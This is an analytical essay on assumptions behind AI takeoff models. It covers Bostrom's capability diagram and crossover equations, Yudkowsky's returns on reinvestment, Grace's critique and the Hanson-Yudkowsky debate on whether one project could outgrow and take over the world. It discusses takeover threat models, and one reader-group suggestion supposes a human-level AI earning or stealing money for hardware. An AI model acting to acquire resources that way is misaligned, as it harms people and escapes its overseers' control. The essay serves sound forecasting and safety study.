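# Assumptions behind models of AI takeoff speed and capability growth

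## Capability curves, their baselines and the crossover point

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level capability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else during it, and when AI systems would start to do most of the work of improving AI. Many of them use models that plot an AI project's capability over time against two reference levels, one for a single human and one for all of humanity. Some of these models are sketches and others are systems of equations, but in both cases much of the answer depends on the modeller's starting assumptions.

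The idea of machines that improve machines predates the capability curves. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, such machines would design all the later ones. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out milestones for this process: a machine near human ability, then one that matches the whole community of computer scientists, then one many times as capable. In his equations, capability grows to infinity in a finite number of years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of such growth from AI self-improvement.

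### The diagram

Much of the present vocabulary comes from one diagram in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The horizontal axis shows time, starting from "now", and the vertical axis shows the intellectual capability of the most advanced AI system. Neither axis has numbers. One curve rises across the page, starting far below everything else in the diagram because the best AI system in 2014 was far below human level on any reasonable measure of general ability.

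The lower of two horizontal lines is the human baseline, which marks what a representative adult can do intellectually with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. This person is more like an office worker with a laptop, a search engine and a spreadsheet than someone working unaided. A machine that beat an unaided clerk at long division would therefore get no closer to the baseline, because the baseline already assumes a calculator.

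Bostrom also fixes the human baseline at its 2014 level, even if individual people become more capable in later years. Economists similarly state incomes in the prices of a base year, so that a bigger number means more goods and not just more inflation. Someone who picks up a better research tool in 2020 therefore rises above the baseline. The baseline is flat because Bostrom fixed the date, not because he predicts that people will stop improving.

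The civilization baseline is higher and represents the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, which Bostrom again fixes at the time of writing, 2014. A system would have to match everything people could do together that year to reach it, whereas the lower baseline requires only the abilities of one competent adult at a desk. More recently, Genewein and colleagues informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, which would put it somewhere between Bostrom's two baselines.

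Bostrom's term for a level vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity is strong superintelligence, which lies above both lines. The takeoff starts when the curve reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches strong superintelligence, though the system may keep improving afterwards.

The curve may also include a crossover, the point beyond which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work and not from work that others do on it. The two baselines are levels of capability that a machine could in principle be tested against, but the crossover depends on who is doing the improving. In the drawing it falls between the human baseline and the civilization baseline, but Bostrom calls it a variable level, and the definition doesn't require it to fall there.

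### How long a takeoff lasts

The diagram separates two periods that are easily confused, the time until takeoff begins and the duration of the takeoff itself. Someone could consistently believe that human-level AI is a century away and that going from there to strong superintelligence would take only a few hours, or that human-level AI is close and the takeoff would be slow. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration alone, and duration matters to him because it determines what people could do during the takeoff.

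A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments could try one policy, see it fail and try another. Universities could train new kinds of experts, and countries that feared an arms race would have time to negotiate treaties and design ways of enforcing them. Most preparations made before the takeoff would become obsolete because people would find better solutions during it.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some time to respond, but not enough to build new political systems or surveillance regimes, so they would have to use the institutions they already had. Bostrom expects turbulence, such as protests by workers who lose their jobs to digital minds over a few years. He also thinks a small group of insiders might keep such a takeoff secret.

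A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people can do almost nothing that they have not arranged in advance. At the slow end of that range, a person might still manage one simple act, comparable to opening the briefcase that holds a president's nuclear codes.

These definitions have loose boundaries. They leave a gap between days and months, and in the next chapter Bostrom counts a takeoff of some weeks as fast. He also mentions the question of how large a fraction of the world economy would take part, which the diagram leaves out.

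### Effort divided by difficulty

The steepness of the curve is the rate at which the system improves, and Bostrom writes that rate as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of improvement.

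For someone learning the piano, optimization power is the practice they put in, where an hour with a good teacher counts for more than an hour of repeating old mistakes. Recalcitrance is the amount of good practice needed to reach the next examination grade. If the next grade takes 100 good hours, a pupil who does ten a week gets there in ten weeks. Doubling the practice to twenty hours a week would cut the wait to five weeks, and so would a grade that took only 50 hours. A fast rise can therefore come from a lot of effort, an easy problem, or both.

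Recalcitrance can rise or fall as a system improves. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. But some improvements make the next ones easier. Bostrom gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the work speeds up again near the end because few pieces and gaps remain.

Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative, since nobody has specified how to quantify intelligence, design effort or recalcitrance. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, describes the equation as true by definition. Someone who knew how much effort had gone into a system and how much the system had improved could calculate its past recalcitrance by dividing the effort by the improvement. Predicting next year's progress would require a separate view of how effort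 and recalcitrance will change.

### Where the crossover falls

Bostrom splits optimization power into three sources, which makes the crossover more exact. There is the effort of the system itself, the effort of the project's own staff, and the part of the rest of the world's effort that ends up improving this particular system, such as advances in chips or published computer science. The crossover comes when

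$$O_{\text{system}} > O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

For example, if the staff contribute six units of effort and the outside world contributes four, the system is past the crossover point once it contributes more than ten.

Grace restates the condition as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and applies it to Google. Suppose the company helps people find things on the internet 10 percent faster. Its employees also use the search engine, perhaps for a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5 percent of their working hours. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so Google makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is very weak. Now suppose that Google also organized its employees' thoughts, planned their meals and drove their cars, and that it made all of these services 10 percent better at once. Its employees might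 then become close to 10 percent more productive, and by Grace's account Google would have reached the crossover.

Some of the fine print sits in Bostrom's endnotes, and it matters for how one applies the idea:

- The ability that counts is skill at the design work of improving AI. A system could be superb at law or medicine and add nothing to its own side of the inequality. Designing a successor counts as self-improvement, and Bostrom suggests treating two systems that improve each other as parts of one larger system.
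- The crossover need not be a sharp moment. There may be a long interval in which the system overtakes the outside researchers at one development task after another. Bostrom's fuller wording asks for the system's effort to dominate across all significant dimensions of improvement, so a system that wrote all its own code but waited on other people for better chips would arguably fall short.
- Only continuing help counts as outside help. For a project that works in complete isolation the world's contribution is close to zero, even though the project began with computers, scientific concepts and educated staff that it owes to the whole world economy and to centuries of earlier work.

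Beyond the crossover, a more capable system applies more effort to its own improvement, which makes it more capable again. Bostrom works through two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is a constant *k*, all the effort comes from the system, and the system spends its whole intelligence *I* on improving itself:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}$$

The result is exponential growth, as with compound interest, and each doubling takes as long as the one before.

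His other case begins earlier, while outsiders still do nearly all the work at a steady level of effort *c* and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. If the same effort keeps buying larger and larger gains, each unit of gain must be getting cheaper, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. Bostrom then supposes that it continues to fall in this way after the system's own effort joins in:

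$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c + I}{1/I} = I\,(c + I)$$

At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so total effort is double its starting level. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The system becomes a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months of the crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinite capability. No real system would get there, since the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system neared the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

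Bostrom presents both cases "for illustration only" and adds that many other trajectories are possible. He introduces the diagram as a schematic aid that ignores some complications for now, and Grace takes the shape of its curve to be an example, not a prediction. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he bases this view on arguments about effort and recalcitrance rather than on the diagram.

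To turn the diagram into a forecast, a modeller has to decide three things the diagram doesn't specify: who shares in the project's knowledge, which tools each side has, and how fast each side grows. A laboratory might publish its methods or sell access to its system, and rivals might copy or steal what it keeps back. The economist Robin Hanson reads the flat lines as meaning that the project shares none of its innovations. The human baseline is a representative adult with the tools of 2014, but the people who work alongside or against an AI project will have the tools of their own day, quite possibly including AI. The three sources of effort in the crossover inequality can also all grow at once, at different rates.

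## The case that one project can outgrow the world

An AI project begins as a tiny part of the world, so it can overtake the rest only by improving much faster than everyone else for long enough. Bostrom considers this a real possibility, as does the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues for it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), mainly from evolution and the history of technology. Both think that further improvements may become easy once a system is near human level, just as the effort going into them starts to grow.

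### Why improvement might get cheap

Bostrom thinks it is unsafe to assume that going beyond human level must be harder than reaching it, since the two stages may involve different kinds of obstacle. One of his examples is whole brain emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain in software. To make the first one, engineers might need hundreds of scanning machines and new ways of interpreting the images. After that, improving it is a software problem, and they can add neurons to one area of the cortex, run the program and see whether it thinks better. Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, would fall sharply at that point and rise again once the engineers had used up the easy changes.

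AI that doesn't copy a brain could also advance suddenly. Suppose programmers have every part of a human-level design except one idea, which eludes them for years. When somebody finally has it, the system might jump from below human level to far above it.

A drop could also come from a system that has two parts, one full of specialized techniques and the other capable of general reasoning, and uses whichever gives the better answer. If the specialized part scores 50, researchers could raise the general part from 10 to 49 without changing what the system can do. Past 50, the whole system would improve as fast as the general part does, even with no increase in the researchers' effort.

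Bostrom adds Yudkowsky's point that a village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though we think of them as opposite extremes. An AI that improved steadily might therefore look dumb for years and then pass through the whole human range in a month.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's reading-group post, objected that the last two points describe low recalcitrance that people mistake for high recalcitrance, and don't explain why it would be low. The objection seems right about the scale. The two-part system does speed up, but only to the pace that its general part had all along. Finding the missing idea would actually lower recalcitrance, but the commenter noted that large drops of this kind are rare in any technology, and that nothing ties them to intelligence in particular.

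Bostrom thinks it is difficult to predict how hard it will be to improve algorithms. He says more about overhangs, which are stocks of unused hardware or written knowledge that a new system could exploit immediately.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes how a hardware overhang could arise. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, there will be a vast amount of cheap computing power to run it on by the time it exists. People could then copy the program across many machines until digital minds outnumbered humans, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. How far this goes depends on how much computing power the first system needs. Bostrom estimates that a project whose AI ran on one personal computer could expand it by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, but that expansion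 would be far more expensive if the AI already filled a supercomputer.

His example of a content overhang is an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old and reads as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington program that processed 500 million web pages. This AI thinks faster than an adult and remembers more, but it knows much less, so its overall ability is perhaps about human level. Then it spends a few weeks reading everything in the Library of Congress. Its algorithms have not improved, but it now knows more than any human.

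An algorithm overhang is also possible, though Bostrom thinks it less likely. He suggests that neural networks may have been one. They needed too much computing power when researchers invented them, and they started winning contests once fast graphics processors made them practical to run.

### Why effort should grow

Before the crossover, most of the extra effort would come from people. Bostrom expects a system that reaches human level to attract money, researchers and computing power, especially if its success takes the world by surprise. People around the world might suddenly start working intensely on what had been a small project, although some of that work would go to its competitors. A single project can have more of the relevant talent than everyone else combined. The Manhattan Project brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos.

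But more funding doesn't always speed up progress. Grace looked for a case where funding had changed sharply and picked renewable energy before she saw the figures. Government funding in developed countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. The rate of technical progress changed surprisingly little in response, and some measures of it were nearly straight lines. A commenter replied that young technologies can absorb a lot of money before they show results, and that the cost of reading a human genome did fall quickly after funding increased. Two cases aren't enough to tell how AI progress would respond to more funding, but they show that the link between investment and speed needs its own evidence.

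After the crossover, most of the extra effort would come from the system itself. Bostrom thinks its capability might in some scenarios double in seconds if the gains come from rewriting code. Growth that required new chip factories would be slower.

### The mathematics of the vertical line

In Bostrom's simpler case, where recalcitrance is a constant *k* and the system does all the work, the solution is

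$$I(t) = I_0\,e^{t/k}$$

Capability doubles every *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. If *k* is one year, each doubling takes a little over eight months. A small enough *k* makes this growth extremely fast, but capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

It does go vertical in the other case, where recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Under the steady outside effort *c* alone, capability doubles every (ln 2)/*c*, so Bostrom's 18-month doubling time makes *c* equal to (ln 2)/18 per month. With the clock starting at the crossover, the equation is

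$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(c+I), \qquad I(0)=c$$

To solve this, divide both sides by *I*(*c* + *I*) and split the fraction:

$$\frac{1}{I\,(c+I)} = \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{1}{I}-\frac{1}{c+I}\right)$$

Integrating from the crossover onwards gives

$$\ln\frac{2I}{c+I} = ct$$

However large *I* becomes, the fraction 2*I*/(*c* + *I*) stays below 2. The left side therefore stays below ln 2, and *t* can never get past (ln 2)/*c*, which is 18 months. Solving for *I* shows the same limit:

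$$I(t) = c\,\frac{2^{t/18}}{2-2^{t/18}}$$

At 18 months the denominator is zero. Each doubling on the way there takes less time than the one before:

| Capability, as a multiple of its level at the crossover | Months after the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 14.9 |
| 16 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.97 |

These results match the box in Bostrom's chapter 4 at the first doubling and at the vertical line. Bostrom puts the thousandfold point at 17.9 months, when the formula gives only about 260-fold, but the formula reaches a thousandfold just two days later. He also ends the box by remarking that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would eventually fail, which must be a slip, since recalcitrance falls throughout this case.

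Both figures are 18 because the doubling time before the crossover and the time from the crossover until the curve goes vertical both equal (ln 2)/*c*. If outsiders had been doubling the system's capability every three years, the curve would go vertical three years after the crossover.

Most of the extreme growth comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance stopped falling at the crossover and everything else stayed the same, the system would be three times as capable 18 months later, and its doubling time would be settling towards 18 months. Outside help matters much less. If it stopped at the crossover while recalcitrance kept falling, the curve would still go vertical after about 26 months.

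The question, then, is whether constant effort has produced larger and larger gains. Bostrom bases his 18-month figure on Moore's law, the doubling of computing power per dollar about every 18 months, combined with progress in software. In an endnote he concedes that chipmakers kept the trend going with rising investment, so hardware alone would not have improved so quickly on constant effort. He thinks the figure is more plausible once software is included. More recent estimates, such as those in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, cover only software and suggest that it is likely improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

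### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky frames a similar question in terms of investment. A mind can work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these produce a mind that can do more work. He calls the resulting gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. This average is also called *k*, but is unrelated to Bostrom's *k*. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons are released late, when fission products decay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, output would have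 doubled every tenth of a second. How soon a return arrives can therefore matter as much as its size. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory is like the slow reactor, while one that can rewrite its own code gets its returns almost at once.

Yudkowsky doesn't mean that minds behave like uranium. He uses *k* to sort opinions about AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work invested, so that 1,000 units of work bring back 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915.
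- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI speeds up growth, but the world economy contributes far more to AI research than any single system does.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come back quickly, so one system can pull away.

His main evidence for large returns is human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If every step up in intelligence took ten times as much natural selection as the previous one, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Brain size also suggests large returns. As the brain's wiring became more efficient, a smaller brain could have done the same thinking with less energy. Brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and now use about 20 percent of the body's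 energy, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

One objection is that selection on brains may have grown much stronger, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that this effect is limited. A mutation with a fitness advantage of *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, so a 3 percent advantage gives it only a 6 percent chance. In a population of 100,000, a successful mutation needs about 768 generations to do so. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk to almost nothing, brains would have nearly stopped improving.

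He expects engineers to do better than this because they can plan ahead. An AI could also help to design a smarter AI, whereas no *Homo erectus* ever helped to design *Homo sapiens*. But he acknowledges that fossils are a poor measure of intelligence, and we can't calculate the returns on better software from a fourfold increase in brain size. The evolutionary record is evidence against the most pessimistic growth curves, but it doesn't show that *k* is far above 1.

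The evidence from technology is mixed. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that computing power, so algorithms had improved a lot. But each doubling of a chess program's computing power raises its rating by only the same amount. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He mostly blames the way people organize science, but the same facts would also be consistent with discoveries getting harder.

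Yudkowsky also tries a deliberately naive calculation with Moore's law. In it, human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves start running on computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the series adds up to 36 months. He doesn't believe the figure, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. But he concludes that progress would fail to speed up at all only if chip design became much harder at exactly the moment AI took it over. More broadly, he argues that no single growth law covers all these cases, and that researchers should model the causes behind each curve.

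### How one project could pull away

Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective thinking as humanity applies to the relevant problems. Even a fast-growing project would have a lot of catching up to do if it had to compete with all of humanity. A crude calculation multiplies 7 billion people by the number of synapses in a brain and the rate at which they fire, and gets about 10^26 operations a second. Yudkowsky thinks this greatly exaggerates the competition, because most people aren't scientists, most scientists don't work on AI, and those who do must sleep, spend years learning what others already know, and explain their ideas in words.

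Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won in 62 moves. But Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and he accepts that this substantially weakens the evidence.

A project must also stay ahead of its rivals, which is difficult if they can copy what it learns. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year when Australia's was growing by 3, and Yudkowsky attributes the difference to knowledge that China could easily import. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they kept falling further behind humans. He thinks an AI project could leave its rivals behind in the same way if the leading laboratories kept their research secret and their systems were too different to exchange parts. A seven-day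 lead might then grow too large to close. If returns were large enough, secrecy would hardly matter, because nobody else would have time to make the same discovery. But chess programs improved faster once developers began to share their code, and Yudkowsky says this made him take more seriously the possibility that rivals would keep up.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an earlier exchange on this point. Hanson objects that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky relies heavily on what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and earlier teams with clever tools did not.

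### Grace's ten steps

Bostrom's chapter doesn't set its argument out as a list of premises. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace does this for him, adding assumptions that the argument seems to need:

1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. When AI reaches human level, recalcitrance will probably fall or stay the same.
3. Optimization power will increase after that point.
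4. The ratio between them will therefore remain high for some time before the crossover.
5. Either a high ratio leads to explosive growth before the crossover, or the crossover is close anyway.
6. Human-level AI will therefore get to the crossover in minutes to years.
7. From there, optimization power will rise faster and faster as the AI becomes more capable.
8. Recalcitrance won't rise much on the way from the crossover to superintelligence.
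9. The AI will therefore go from the crossover to superintelligence in minutes to years.
10. The whole journey from human level to superintelligence will therefore probably take minutes to years.

Grace considers step 5 the most controversial. A project can improve quickly on other people's work and still be nowhere near supplying most of its own inputs. She points out that many projects attract more effort as they become promising without growing to rival the rest of the world. For AI to differ, either the increase in effort or the position of the crossover would have to be unusual, and Bostrom gives no numbers for either. She calls the case weak but does not say its conclusion is false. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly reports that the group has seen no convincing argument that a large jump in progress is more likely around artificial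 general intelligence than the very low base rate for all technologies. That is a narrower question, since growth could be explosive without a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky gives some reason to think the crossover is close. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so an AI might not need to match human computer scientists before its improvements start to build on one another. It could make worse changes than they do but many more of them. He guesses that the threshold is somewhere between a better version of today's automatic code optimizers and a fast, parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. The range is very wide, and he says his estimate rests mostly on ignorance.

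Step 8 needs support too. Bostrom admits that nobody yet knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve in this region. He allows that the first human-level system may need expensive supercomputers and may arrive after Moore's law has ended, which is partly why he doesn't rule out a slow takeoff.

### Would the overhangs still be there?

Grace doubts that the overhangs, which are supposed to make step 2 plausible, would last long enough. An AI that reads extremely fast would presumably have read most of the internet already, while learning to read well. Developers who could improve a weaker system by buying cheap hardware would have bought it. On this view, AI reaches human level by using up every easy source of improvement along the way. Any remaining overhang would also provide only a single boost, which couldn't sustain growth.

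A participant in the reading group suggested that a system might need some threshold ability before it could use these resources. Perhaps systems below human level can't read, so they couldn't use the library until one of them learned to. But the same participant recognized that someone would then have to explain why the ability to read would appear so suddenly. Another suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more hardware. This would help a few hackers in a basement much more than a government project that already had plenty.

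Events since 2014 have largely supported Grace's view on written content. Developers train language models by having them predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet. The models improved by learning from this text while they were still far below human level at most tasks, without first having to understand text as well as a ten-year-old. Some content overhang may remain, since better methods could extract more from the same text and much knowledge is in private records. But Bostrom's picture of a system that reaches human level before it has read all this material no longer fits how people build AI.

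Hardware is less clear-cut. Developers of the largest models already spend heavily on computing power, so few could cheaply expand it a thousandfold. But training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same machines to run a great many copies at once.

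## The case that a project grows with the world it depends on

Hanson agrees that machines will probably become better than people at nearly every mental task. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he objected to the idea of a "local explosion". In this scenario, a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and within weeks the machine can take over the world. Hanson expects economic growth to speed up, perhaps unevenly, but he finds this degree of unevenness very hard to believe. Much of his reasoning comes from a debate he had with Yudkowsky on the same point over several weeks in 2008.

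### What the flat lines leave out

Hanson starts from the human baseline in Bostrom's diagram, which is a flat line. The technological aids in that baseline include all the software that anyone can buy. If the project sold its improvements, everyone's tools would get better and the line would rise. Hanson infers that the line is flat because the project shares nothing and tools outside it hardly improve during the period shown.

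The diagram doesn't quite support this reading, because Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 level, so they would stay flat even if the project gave everything away. But fixed baselines don't show the problem that worries Hanson. A system could pass the 2014 civilization baseline and still be far behind the civilization of its own time, which is the one a project would have to surpass to take over the world.

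Hanson questions how a small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined. Other people are already trying hard to write better software and to find general methods that make software easier to write. Better software may help people write still better software, but if that is nearly as true outside the project as inside it, both sides speed up and the project gains little ground. He adds that Bostrom's list of the advantages digital minds have over biological ones doesn't explain how one project could innovate faster than the rest, because all software shares those advantages.

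He is also wary of equations in which growth goes to infinity. It is easy to get this result by modeling only two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. Usually dozens of factors change together, with several feedback loops among them, and the total still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Hanson objects to predictions of an explosion in software that people write, but he makes an exception for whole brain emulation. An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so the last step could bring a sudden gain. A working emulation would also move a lot of existing intelligence into machines at once, which is easier than creating it.

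Hanson's best-known analogy is about someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square until everyone bows down. But industry took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places, and Hanson thinks superintelligence will be similar. The analogy illustrates his view but can't establish it, since the atomic bomb was also a powerful new technology and one project did build it first. Whether AI is more like industry or the bomb depends on how many separate improvements it needs and how easily they spread.

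### UberTool and Engelbart

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes they form a loop in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and the help is strong, all of these tools can get better quickly. UberTool has found a promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions on improving them over many rounds. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own developers until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

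Hanson, who invented UberTool as a hypothetical company, asks what would convince an investor that its plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counts no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky replies that UberTool would need something on the scale of the emergence of animal brains or human brains, and that farming is too low a standard.

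The nearest real case Hanson knows is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think better, including about how to improve computers. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He understood what these tools would look like long before most people did, and he had a skilled team for years. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped him much, because he would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that come from a large community of builders and users.

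Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the world, but he attributes this to the limits of tools like the mouse. Word processing speeds up typing, but the hard part of inventing something happens in the brain, which the software doesn't improve. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's effort goes into using a typewriter, then an estimated 20 percent improvement would be only 2 percent. Dependence on outsiders shrinks the gain further. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by just half a percent. Yudkowsky says things might have gone differently if every click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by one point.

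The two largely agree about ordinary companies, but they disagree about whether AI could do the work that a project now gets from outside. Yudkowsky thinks it could, and that races become less stable as competitors do more of their own research and manufacturing. He imagines countries racing to run emulated researchers on extremely fast computers. If these researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people, a one-hour lead is worth more than a year of work. He doesn't expect this future, but he thinks any race between systems that can do their own research would be unstable in the same way.

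Hanson answers with his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argues that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient space colonies, factories that make all their own parts and AI programs that need little from anyone else, perhaps because our ancestors lived in small tribes that supplied themselves. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that a project would gain by cutting itself off early. It is a weaker reason once AI can replace most of what the project used to buy, and history has no example of that.

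### Many modules or a few methods

Hanson's doubts about self-sufficient projects come partly from his view of intelligence, which he defines as average ability across many mental tasks. The human brain evolved many specialized modules, and most tasks use many of them. That alone could explain why people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, even if the quality of each module varied independently of the others.

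Programmers have been building libraries of software modules for decades. The work is slow because code that works in one setting often fails in a slightly different one. Hanson thinks a system that could innovate better than everyone else in many fields would need much better versions of thousands of modules. He considers this far too much for a project of the size that built nuclear weapons or rockets. Such a project couldn't avoid this by specializing in learning, since it would have to become better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

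Hanson also doesn't expect much from a better architecture, the overall design of a system. He worked as an AI researcher for nine years, until about 1994, and never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. During the debate he imagined twenty deep insights, each of which makes a system twice as effective, which is just enough for it to find the next one. Together they would make the system 2^20, or about a million, times as effective. Hanson thinks even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world, and he sees no evidence that so many powerful insights exist. But according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on both men's predictions, Yudkowsky suggested at a live rematch in 2011 that about ten insights, and possibly only one or two important ones, might take AI from below human level to above it.

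A reader of Hanson's review objected that large changes often come from a new way of seeing a problem. Ignaz Semmelweis reduced deaths in a maternity ward by getting doctors to wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean reorganized world trade around the shipping container. These cases show that a single idea can be worth more than many improvements to individual parts. They are weak evidence that one project could get far ahead of the others, though, because other shipping lines copied the container.

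Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. His 1980s program Eurisko could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for rewriting rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller, then stopped finding improvements. Lenat decided that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little, so he began Cyc, a vast database of common-sense facts that people enter by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and admired Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had lacked insight into the problems it was searching through, and that Cyc had almost no real knowledge, only English words attached to other English words. He was right about Cyc, which modern language models don't use. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong form.

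Language models also count against the idea that people must build intelligence module by module. One large network learns to translate, write programs and answer legal questions without a separate module for each. If a few general learning methods produce most of an AI's abilities, Hanson is wrong that there is no single place to improve intelligence, and a project with a better method could improve at thousands of tasks at once. His 2014 guess that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" already looks far too slow.

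Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was simpler and more general than even he had expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives him only partial credit, because it finds no clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would generalize so well. He did argue that an AI with humanlike ability in biology research would need a whole mind behind it, one that could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI without that breadth to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

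But general learning methods still need something to learn from. Hanson calls this content, and it includes all the knowledge and habits that people have built up over their history. In 2011 he argued that if a few humans were given better brains and left in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more content. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, as strong evidence against this because it reached superhuman level at the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to make quick progress without much content.

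The evidence since then mostly favours Hanson on content. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and a huge number of possible moves, first learned from human games. Language models depend on human writing too, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture. A better learning method would help a project on many tasks, but the project would still depend on knowledge that the rest of the world produced and that its rivals can mostly use too.

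Later stages of training again involve something like Hanson's modules. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where AI models practice skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. The essay argues that all this work will be pointless if models soon learn on the job by themselves. Until they do, many skills will need separate effort, some of it from outside the laboratory.

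A project could also improve quickly at AI research but much less at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) observes that AI companies have narrowed their aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research. He questions the assumption that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after they automate that research. If he is right, a laboratory could automate its own improvement and still depend on other people for much of what it needs.

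### Dependence on hardware

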